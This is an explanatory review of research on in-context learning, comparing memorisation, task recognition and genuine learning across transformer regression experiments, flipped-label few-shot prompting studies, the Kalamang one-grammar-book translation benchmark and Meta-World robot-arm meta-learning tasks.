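Garg and colleagues used linear functions with 20 coefficients and drew a new one for every training sequence, about 32 million in all. On new functions, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gets the exact answer from 20 noiseless examples. To check whether memorisation could explain the result, they calculated that a system that had stored all 32 million functions and always picked the best one would have an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 functions reached a similar error to the one trained on 32 million, although the best of 10,000 stored functions would have an error of about 0.5.

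That rules out picking a single stored function, but a system could still blend several. It also doesn't show how few training functions would be enough.

### Two formulas

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, addressed both questions by fixing the number of training tasks. They drew M linear functions, each with eight coefficients sampled from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and trained a transformer only on those. Each sequence had up to 16 examples, with new inputs and new noise (variance σ² = 0.25) added to each output. They then tested the transformer on the M training functions and on new functions drawn from the same distribution.

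Each test has its own best possible predictor. If the function is certainly one of the M, Bayes' rule weights each stored function by how well it fits the examples so far, and the best estimate is the weighted average:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Researchers call this the memorising predictor, or dMMSE. If the function can be anything from the bell curve, the best estimate is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples but pulls the coefficients towards zero while there is little evidence:

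ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not use the stored functions.

The name "memorising predictor" is slightly misleading, because the predictor performs task recognition by using its context to identify which stored function applies. It is limited because it assigns zero probability to every function outside its list.

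The difference is easiest to see with a single coefficient, a slope. Suppose the stored slopes are +1 and −1, the true slope is 0.5, and every example is x = 1, y = 0.5. After one example, the error is 0.5 for slope +1 and 1.5 for slope −1. These errors give weights of exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011, so the memoriser's estimate is (0.607 − 0.011)/(0.607 + 0.011) = 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4. The table also includes a case where the true slope is +1 and every example is x = 1, y = 1.

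| True slope | Examples seen | Memoriser's estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1 (stored) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (stored) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the new slope, more examples make the memoriser more certain of a wrong answer. It is right almost immediately on the stored slope, while ridge regression takes several examples to catch up. All training functions are stored, so a transformer that fully minimised its training error would become the memoriser, however large M was. A transformer can therefore learn new functions well only if it does not fully minimise that error.

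### Where the threshold lies

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new functions. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The memoriser's answers also get closer to ridge regression as the number of training tasks grows, because the stored functions cover more of the possibilities, but the transformer came close to ridge regression with far fewer tasks.

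This change was gradual, so a plot of the errors shows no obvious threshold. Raventós and colleagues found one by checking how further training changed the network. They kept the number of tasks, M, the same and doubled, then quadrupled, the number of sequences in each training step. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the network more like the memoriser, as expected, but with 32,768 or more it made the network more like ridge regression. When they doubled the number of training steps instead, the crossover was again between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

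They also tested whether the transformer was just a memoriser that recalled its training functions imprecisely. They replaced each stored function in the memoriser's formula with a small cloud of similar functions and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. In another test, they used functions halfway between two training functions. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did no better than the memoriser on these. With 1,024 it did better than the memoriser but fell short of ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

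Mikulik and colleagues found that meta-trained networks behave almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent for their training distribution. Raventós and colleagues' network could handle new tasks because, above the threshold number of training tasks, it departed from Bayes-optimal behaviour for its training distribution.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ with 32. This growth is slow compared with the space of possible functions, which grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. A network with more capacity can apparently memorise more tasks before it stops memorising, although widening the larger transformer did not raise its threshold.

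The number of training tasks needed depends on the kind of task. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made tasks from MNIST's handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. They had no formula for the best predictor, so they measured how much accuracy rose between the first and last prediction in a sequence. With few training tasks, accuracy did not rise even on those tasks, because the network had already memorised the answers. With more, it rose only on training tasks, which is task recognition. With at least 8,192, it also rose on new tasks, including ones made from scrambled pictures of clothes. After 99 labelled examples of clothes, a network meta-trained only on digits classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time.

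This measure separates recall, recognition and learning by behaviour alone, though only for a tester who has a list of the training tasks.

### Learning from context appears, then fades

Regression forces a network to use its examples, because x alone does not determine y. But in text, most words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next, so a model could store those meanings. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using Omniglot characters whose labels never changed. Each sequence had eight labelled characters followed by one to classify, so the network could either store every label or find a matching character in the sequence and copy its label.

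Each strategy had its own test. The first used new characters, randomly assigned to the labels 0 and 1, so the model could get the answer only from the sequence. The second used familiar characters but left the one to be labelled out of the examples, so the model had to rely on memory.

Transformers learned from context when characters came in bursts, with the same one appearing several times in a sequence, and when there were many classes that each appeared rarely. Giving a character several possible labels and adding more variation between drawings of it also helped. Most of these changes made the transformers worse at recalling stored labels. They could both learn from context and recall stored labels when a few classes were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural language. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn from context on this data.

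Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning later disappeared. Accuracy on the first test rose and then fell while the training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline. More classes slowed the decline, and a moderately skewed mix of common and rare classes delayed it. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent it for as long as they trained.

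The strategy that replaces learning from context combines recall with information from the context. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a two-layer transformer trained on sequences with two labelled characters and a query. When they swapped the two labels, the network gave the swapped label early in training and the original label by the end. Yet the network at the end of training did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the sequence. It had stored which label belonged to which character, but it used that knowledge to choose among the labels in the sequence.

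A no-context baseline would have missed this, because the network fails when the examples are removed, which looks like evidence that it had been learning from them. Swapping the labels shows that it was using stored answers. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, and the switch between them took place in the first. Learning from context persisted when the query was identical to one of the example drawings, instead of a different drawing of the same character. That is a fairly modest kind of learning, since the network only has to find an exact match and copy its label.

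### Is the general solution an unfinished memoriser?

The same rise and fall occurs in regression. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave increasingly like ridge regression, then shift towards memorising. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used Markov chains, which are random sequences where each symbol depends on the one before. It found a threshold at only about 64 chains, and also found that the general solution can fade with further training. The paper identified four procedures competing within one network and warned that general claims about in-context learning may not hold across settings.

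Carroll and colleagues explain the turn as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, put a similar idea into a formula. They treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memoriser's and the general learner's, where the odds in favour of the memoriser are

log(odds) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's training loss is than the general learner's, and C is how much more complex the memoriser is. The complexity estimates come from compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The constants γ and α, and a third constant inside C, come from fitting the formula to trained networks. Early in training N is small, so C is larger than the first term and the formula favours the simpler general learner. Later the first term exceeds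 C and the formula favours the memoriser.

Adding tasks raises C, because the memoriser has more to store, and lowers ΔL, because the two predictors agree more often. Both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling C while ΔL stayed the same would make the switch take four times as long to happen. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions, and it fitted two other kinds of task about as well.

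On this account, the threshold may depend partly on how long the networks are trained. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that networks above the threshold only move towards the general solution. In a game of guessing the mix of balls in an urn, they found that networks drifted slowly towards the memoriser even with many tasks. Raventós and colleagues had anticipated this objection and trained their smaller transformer four times as long, but the threshold did not change. A slow enough drift could still go undetected in a test of that length.

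Theory has not settled the question either. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey et al., 2024) derives a sharp transition from memorising to learning in a simplified transformer. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) objects that such simplified networks cannot fully represent the memorising solution, so they could never move back towards it.

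Turnbull and Simon argue that the general solution is an underfitted version of the memorising one. For example, if the two training tasks have slopes +1 and −1, the memoriser's estimate after one example with x = 1 is tanh(4y), an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1. If a network has so far learned only a straight line, the line that minimises its error on those tasks is 0.8y, which is also the ridge regression estimate (y/1.25). At y = 0.5 this network would estimate 0.4, as the general learner does, although it has trained only on slopes of +1 and −1.

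This works because the best straight line depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes, which are 0 and 1 here, the same as for the bell curve. The bend in the S-curve comes from statistics beyond these two. The first that differs is the average fourth power of the slope, which is 1 for the two stored slopes and 3 for the bell curve. Turnbull and Simon show that kernel regression, a much simpler method than a transformer, learns the parts of the memoriser's formula in this order. The early parts approximate ridge regression, and the later ones move the estimate towards the stored tasks.

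If so, the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random sample looks more like a bell curve. They tested this with transformers trained on 256 tasks, far below Raventós and colleagues' threshold for functions with eight coefficients. All the networks first approached ridge regression, but those trained on ordinary random tasks then began to memorise. Memorising began later when the tasks were chosen to have less kurtosis, a measure based on the fourth power. With the kurtosis removed, the network stayed close to ridge regression throughout training. A simpler network learned to handle new functions with three coefficients from just four carefully chosen tasks.

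This is strong evidence that the threshold is not a fixed number of tasks. The number still matters, because people who collect training tasks can rarely choose the tasks' fourth moments. The theory also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and it still implies that a network would memorise eventually. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also defines diversity by something other than a count, namely how little the sets of directions spanned by the tasks overlap.

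### From the toy to a large model

In these experiments the tester knows every training task and the formulas for both the memoriser and the general learner, but none of these are known for a commercial language model. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone count them. There is also no equivalent of ridge regression for following an unfamiliar instruction, so a mediocre score could reflect either memorisation or a hard problem.

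Knowing the formulas would not always help to tell recognition from learning. If the stored slopes were spaced 0.01 apart and their frequencies followed the bell curve, the memoriser would also estimate about 0.4 in the worked example. Once stored tasks cover a family densely enough, recognition and learning give the same answers, and telling them apart requires testing outside the family. The same difficulty arises with puzzle benchmarks whose developers can generate training puzzles in bulk.

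The effect of network size also differs between experiments. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, whereas Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that wider networks were slower to lose the ability to learn from context. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but suggested that the many rare words in natural language might explain why nobody had reported the same loss in them.

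*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout training. In one test, the answers to the example sums are 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the count answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. Both answers depend on the context, but only the second counts as adaptation, because the first makes performance worse.

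The largest OLMo3 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues found similar jumps when they swapped the labels on film reviews. In that test, small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while large ones more often followed the prompt. These jumps differ from the slow, one-way fade of the small networks. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow procedures compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails. Scores on ordinary tests stayed level throughout, so someone with only the 2.19-trillion-token version would have had no sign that the model could do the sums 20 billion tokens earlier.

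## Few-shot prompts: recognising a known task or learning a new one

Wen and colleagues' test with swapped film reviews is one of a series of experiments on how language models use the examples in a prompt. Prompting with examples spread in 2020 with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Accuracy rose when users put a few labelled examples before a question, so the few-shot image test seemed to carry over to text.

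But the image classifiers had not been trained on the test classes, whereas GPT-3's training data included many film reviews. GPT-3 may already have been able to classify reviews, and the examples may only have indicated that this was the task. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) formalises this idea. It assumes that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks and proves that a model can then learn those tasks efficiently from a prompt. In its analysis, the examples do more to identify the task than to teach it.

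### One prompt, four sets of labels

A prompt might contain several film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, each followed by the label "positive" or "negative". The model must then label a new review, "A warm and funny film". A pure recogniser identifies the task as sentiment classification from the reviews and label words, then answers using what it learned in training. A pure learner makes no use of what "positive" means and infers how to label the new review only from which labels follow which reviews in the prompt.

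| Labels on the examples | Recogniser's answer | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | a guess |
| Flipped | positive | negative |
| Symbols (@ after good reviews, # after bad) | a guess | @ |

Scored against the true labels, the recogniser gets 100% in each of the first three rows, while the learner gets 100%, about 50% and 0%. With symbols, the recogniser scores 50% and the learner 100%. Ordinary benchmarks use correct labels, so they can't distinguish the two. With flipped labels, a very low score indicates learning.

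Pan and colleagues' definition of recognition makes the same point formally. The prediction would be unchanged if someone kept the list of texts and the list of labels but lost the record of which went with which:

p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, texts, labels)

### Random labels, then flipped ones

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label version on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They tested each model with two methods, one choosing the label most likely given the text and the other choosing the label that made the text most likely. The 26 datasets covered classification and multiple-choice questions, and each prompt had 16 examples. Random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points out of 100, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

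With two classes, a random label is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement it had gained from the examples, but its classification performance dropped by nearly 10%.

Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested, and replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models seem to have picked up the subject matter and the permitted answers from the prompt, and the link between them from pretraining.

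Random labels made the least difference to MetaICL, at 0.1 to 0.9 points. It was the only model meta-trained on prompts with examples, and Min and colleagues suggest that this training encouraged it to ignore how inputs were paired with labels. The likely reason is that "positive" means the same thing in every training task, which is the same problem Yin and colleagues found with fixed image labels.

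A year later, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested models with up to 540 billion parameters and flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt. They used six two-class tasks, including sentiment and hate speech, with 16 examples per class. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. Reversing every answer would have lowered its score to 9.7%, so its score fell by 84% of that drop. With flipped labels, no GPT-3 model of any size scored below chance.

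Google's PaLM models dropped as low as 31%. After instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, they no longer fell below chance. But when Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", tuning raised the smallest PaLM's accuracy by 9.6 points. Tuning apparently strengthened the models' ability to learn new labels, but strengthened their use of word meanings more. Scale also mattered with these labels. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion.

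Pan and colleagues used two of the four versions, measuring recognition with random labels and learning with symbols. They tested three model families, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. Because even "0" is associated with "negative" in pretraining text, they reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt. Accuracy with random labels barely changed with model size or the number of examples, and the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples. Accuracy with symbols rose with both model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the correct words.

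Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the abilities to recognise a known task and to learn a new one compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition learned less well from prompts.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Those models are several generations old. More recent label experiments have mostly used open-weight models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, so it is less clear how the leading commercial models respond to flipped labels.

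Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% over eight tasks with no examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. Accuracy suggests a different conclusion, because on sentiment tasks one flipped example lowered it by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. The model was still moving towards the flipped labels at eight examples, where the test stopped. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned its flipped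 tasks.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, treat the flip as a matter of degree. They gave Qwen3 models prompts with 12 examples, once with natural label words and once with the words exchanged, and measured the margin. This is the log-probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. Let R be the pull of the examples and P the pull of word meaning. The two pulls work together in the natural prompt and against each other in the flipped one, so

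natural margin = R + P, flipped margin = R − P.

| Qwen3 base model | Natural margin | Flipped margin | R (examples) | P (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both pulls grow with model size, but R grows faster. The smallest model shows no clear preference, while the largest, with a margin of 1.05, favours the flipped label by almost three to one. This reproduces Wei and colleagues' result in much smaller models, but without a sudden jump. Instruction tuning multiplied both pulls in the 4-billion-parameter model by about 2.5, so their ratio hardly changed. The bias towards word meaning that Wei and colleagues found after tuning may therefore not be general.

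Gao and Gao also traced the model's internal steps. In the middle layers, the model attaches the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. When it reaches the new sentence, it computes that sentence's class, finds the labels stored with the same class and copies them. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied models with up to 34 billion parameters and examined their attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words. Some heads steered the output towards the permitted labels, and largely different ones picked the correct label.

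Somewhat larger models can also override associations learned in training that are unrelated to label words. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B had to name colours and count things in images that contradicted those associations. Sixteen examples made the correct answers far more probable, and the probabilities on ordinary images hardly changed.

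Examples have become much less useful on familiar problems, since a model that recognises the task from the question alone doesn't need examples to identify it. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples rarely helped strong models reason better and mainly showed them how to format the answer. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding worked examples lowered the accuracy of reasoning models, even when the examples were excellent.

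### The argument from wrong labels

Min and colleagues found that performance held up when the examples had wrong labels. They claimed that the models relied very little on the pairing of texts and labels, which is weaker than claiming that the models learned nothing from the examples.

Wrong labels in the examples do little harm only for some models and some kinds of wrong label. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) found that flipped labels usually made models significantly worse. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters by giving them eight examples all labelled "cat", then asking about descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

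Liu argues that the models only retrieve an answer from the labels in the prompt. As evidence, he notes that they gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% after a mixture of nonsense labels. That conclusion seems premature, because a good learner might do the same. Eight identical labels are fair evidence that the answer is always "cat", and nobody who had seen only nonsense labels would expect the next label to be "dog".

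The argument also assumes that wrong labels would have made a model that learned from its examples perform worse. But a model can also learn from the texts and the label words, even when they are wrongly paired. Min and colleagues' models used both to work out what kind of task they had, which also counts as adaptation.

A learner with a strong prior can also look like a recogniser until it has seen enough examples. Suppose a model starts out 100 to 1 in favour of "positive" having its usual meaning, and each flipped example is three times as likely if the meanings have been swapped. The odds still favour the usual meaning by 100 to 81 after four examples, but favour the swap by 243 to 100 after five. An experimenter who stopped at four would wrongly conclude that the model ignores labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fitted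 a similar belief-updating model to a language model's answers. The fitted model closely predicted how far the language model adopted flipped sentiment labels, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. The language model needed many more examples to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

Finally, a model that ignores the input-label pairing when it is unnecessary may still be able to use it. Large models do use the pairing when symbol labels make it necessary.

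A defender of the argument can still make a narrower claim. In the symbol prompt, the model can already distinguish good reviews from bad, so once it has identified sentiment as the relevant feature, the examples need to supply only one bit of information, that good reviews get @. The labels added equally little in Huang and colleagues' Omniglot experiment, where the network could group the characters without them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large models may be mapping symbols back to concepts from pretraining, which they call "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". The look-up that Gao and Gao traced fits that description.

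Label experiments can't easily refute this narrower claim, and broader studies give it some support. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, concludes that learning from prompts meets the mathematical definition of learning but generalises poorly to unseen tasks. A better test would need both unfamiliar labels and content missing from the training data.

### A language from one grammar book

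The Kalamang language has little presence on the internet beyond a single grammar book, according to *SIEVE* (2026). Tanzer and colleagues built a benchmark around that book, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). A model receives the 500-page grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in its prompt, then translates new sentences between Kalamang and English. Their results suggested that a language model could learn to translate a language from a grammar book, as a linguist might.

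A grammar book contains both explanations and translated example sentences, and MTOB had not tested them separately. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, split the book into these two parts and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation.

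| Contents of the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No Kalamang material | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book, the word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The same without the explanations | 40.7 | 46.6 |

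The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book, but they improved the translations less than a plain word list did. Adding them to the translated material raised the score by 3.6 points in one direction and lowered it by 0.3 in the other. When Aycock and colleagues laid out the sentences more neatly, with a grammatical note under each word, the 3.6-point gain shrank to 0.7. The best predictor of a prompt's score was the share of the test sentences' vocabulary that the prompt contained.

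The sentence pairs and word lists raised the score far above the no-context baseline in the first row. The model therefore did adapt, using information it could hardly have recalled. But it seems to have taken mostly vocabulary from the prompt, and there is little sign that it learned grammar rules from the explanations. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's sentences, and it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

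The model could make some use of grammar in another form. Aycock and colleagues asked it to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical role. It got 40.1% right with the whole book, 45.4% with only the translated material, and 46.1% with that material plus a short list of the language's grammatical features, such as word order. The last gain is very small, and the test had only 97 sentences.

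These results come from a 2024 model, and a current one might learn more from the explanations. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tests the skill directly by inventing pairs of formal languages and putting their complete grammar in the prompt. Accuracy fell markedly with larger grammars and longer sentences. Typical errors were choosing the wrong word, making one up or leaving one untranslated. *CL-bench* (2026) covers a wider range of new knowledge, with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material. GPT-5.1 was the best model in its February 2026 results, solving 23.7% of the tasks, but is now well behind the leaders.

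Invented languages have another advantage over Kalamang. The Kalamang grammar is online, so any newer model may have read it in training. *SIEVE* prints no sample questions from the benchmark, to avoid leaking them. The scores of 11.0 and 12.7 without any material apply only to Gemini 1.5 Flash, so researchers would have to measure them again for each new model.

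## Meta-World: robot-arm tasks with new goals and new skills

When an agent learns from scratch in a simulator, researchers can again list every training task, but they must still decide how different the test tasks should be. In early work on meta-reinforcement learning, the difference was very small.

A common test used a simulated runner, with each task defined by a target speed in one version and a direction in another. The speed version is still in use. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) drew targets between 0 and 2 and gave its agent 100 steps per attempt. The latent is one number, which an agent can find from very little evidence. If the reward at each step is minus the gap between the runner's speed and the target, an agent that stands still and gets −1.3 can conclude that the target is 1.3, with 99 steps left to run at that speed. If the task is only to run forwards or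 backwards, the latent is a single bit and one step reveals it. The *METTA* agent did well from its first attempt and its rewards then stayed level, as one would expect if it had nothing left to find out.

These tests involve task inference, but every task needs the same skill, running. Yu, Quillen and colleagues argued in *Meta-World* (2019) that an agent trained on such a narrow set of tasks cannot generalise to entirely new behaviour. They pointed out that an agent that has never encountered a door is unlikely to learn quickly how to open one.

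### Fifty skills and three settings

Meta-World has 50 skills for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a window, hammering a screw and putting a puck on a shelf. The arm, the table and the controls are the same for every skill. At each step the agent chooses how to move the hand in three dimensions and how hard to close the gripper. An attempt usually counts as a success if the object ends up within a few centimetres of its goal.

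Each skill covers many tasks because the simulator varies the positions of objects and goals. Yu and colleagues call this parametric variation, since a few numbers can describe how one puck-reaching task differs from another. They call the difference between skills, such as reaching for a puck and opening a window, non-parametric because it can't be described this way. The benchmark's three meta-learning settings use the two kinds of variation differently.

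| Setting | Meta-training | Meta-test |
|---|---|---|
| ML1 | One skill, 50 sets of object and goal positions | The same skill, 50 new sets of positions |
| ML10 | 10 skills, varied positions | 5 other skills, varied positions |
| ML45 | 45 skills, varied positions | 5 other skills, varied positions |

ML1 resembles the runner tests, although the movements are harder. ML10 and ML45 test new kinds of task. They also vary the positions within each skill, because an agent could otherwise memorise which position means a door and which means a drawer. This variation sometimes makes tasks from different skills look almost the same. For example, closing a drawer can resemble pushing a block. Yu and colleagues hoped that such overlaps would help agents generalise.

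Meta-World also uses training skills chosen to resemble the held-out ones. In ML10, the agent trains on opening doors and closing drawers, and the test includes closing doors and opening drawers.

### Why the goal has to be hidden

The agent observes 39 numbers. Eighteen give the positions of the hand, the gripper and up to two objects, and another 18 give the same information for the previous step. The last three are the coordinates of the goal, which ML1 replaces with zeros.

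If the agent could see the goal's coordinates, it could take the puck straight there and ignore its rewards. Blanking them serves the same purpose as shuffling the labels in image tasks, because the agent then has to move around and observe how the reward changes. If it learned in training how reward depends on distance, the rewards at four well-chosen points are in principle enough to locate the goal.

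Yu and colleagues suggested camera images as a future extension, but warned that if the image reveals the task, meta-learning algorithms "will memorize the training tasks rather than learning to adapt". A target painted on the table would reveal the task, as the coloured wall does in the button room.

Part of this problem exists in ML10 and ML45 even without a camera. *AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent might tell a pick-and-place task from a door-opening task after one look at the objects. Researchers also disagree about whether the agent sees the goal. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) states that meta-reinforcement learning agents get zeros in place of the goal. Najar and colleagues hide the goal in ML1 but show it in ML10 and ML45, and describe this as the standard convention among the methods they compare. An agent that sees both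 the objects and the goal has very little to infer when the task uses a familiar skill. A held-out skill is still a challenge, because an agent that sees a lever and a target may not know how levers move.

### The first results

Yu and colleagues tested MAML, RL² and PEARL, which condenses the agent's experience into a probabilistic estimate of the task. The figures below come from a later version of their paper. Each is the highest success rate reached, averaged over skills and ten training runs.

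| Method | ML10, training skills | ML10, held-out skills | ML45, training skills | ML45, held-out skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

RL²'s success rate fell by more than half on new skills. MAML's gap between training and held-out skills on ML45 is under one point, but mostly because its training score was poor. PEARL did better on the five held-out ML45 skills than on the ones it had practised, which suggests that those five are easier than the average training skill. There is no no-context baseline for any of these figures, so it is unclear how much of the 30% to 40% success came from adaptation, since an agent that pushes whatever is in front of it will sometimes close a door without having inferred the task.

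A low score could also mean that the agent never learned the training skills. A standard reinforcement learning method could learn each of the 50 skills to some degree when trained on that skill alone. Yu and colleagues also trained one network on many skills at once, giving it the identity of the current skill. The best method scored 68.3% with ten skills and 38.5% with all 50.

Grigsby and colleagues attribute much of this difficulty to rewards. Easier skills start earning large rewards early, so they dominate the training signal. The researchers changed the training objectives to make reward size matter less, which more than doubled the original RL²'s success rate on ML45's training skills for the same amount of practice. They reported results only for those 45 skills because they consider 45 too few for an agent to learn how to adapt to new ones.

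### Fine-tuning as a rival

In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Abbeel and James (2022) tested whether ordinary training followed by fine-tuning could match meta-learning for agents, as it had for images. They trained one network on all the training tasks, then continued ordinary reinforcement learning on each test task. They compared this baseline with PEARL, RL² and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML, though they did not run every method on every benchmark.

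The three benchmarks were progressively harder. In Coinrun, a Procgen game, agents trained on up to 10,000 levels and then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new ones. In RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks with rewards only for success, they trained on ten tasks and were then given an eleventh. In the Atari experiments, they trained on five or ten games and then had 100,000 steps on each of five other games.

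On Coinrun, fine-tuning learned fastest and reached the highest final reward. RL² did not improve at all on new levels, although it had learned the training levels about as well as the multi-task network (an average reward of 7.8 against 7.5, with 10,000 levels). On RLBench, fine-tuning matched Reptile, and both did much better than PEARL or training from scratch. On Atari, training from scratch was competitive with the other methods, so pretraining had helped little.

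Zhao and colleagues also tested the multi-task network on each RLBench task before it had any practice there, which is a no-context baseline.

| Held-out task | Success on the ten training tasks | Success on the held-out task before practice |
|---|---|---|
| Push a button | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Pick up a cup | 67.3% | 36.4% |
| Turn on a lamp | 68.6% | 3.3% |
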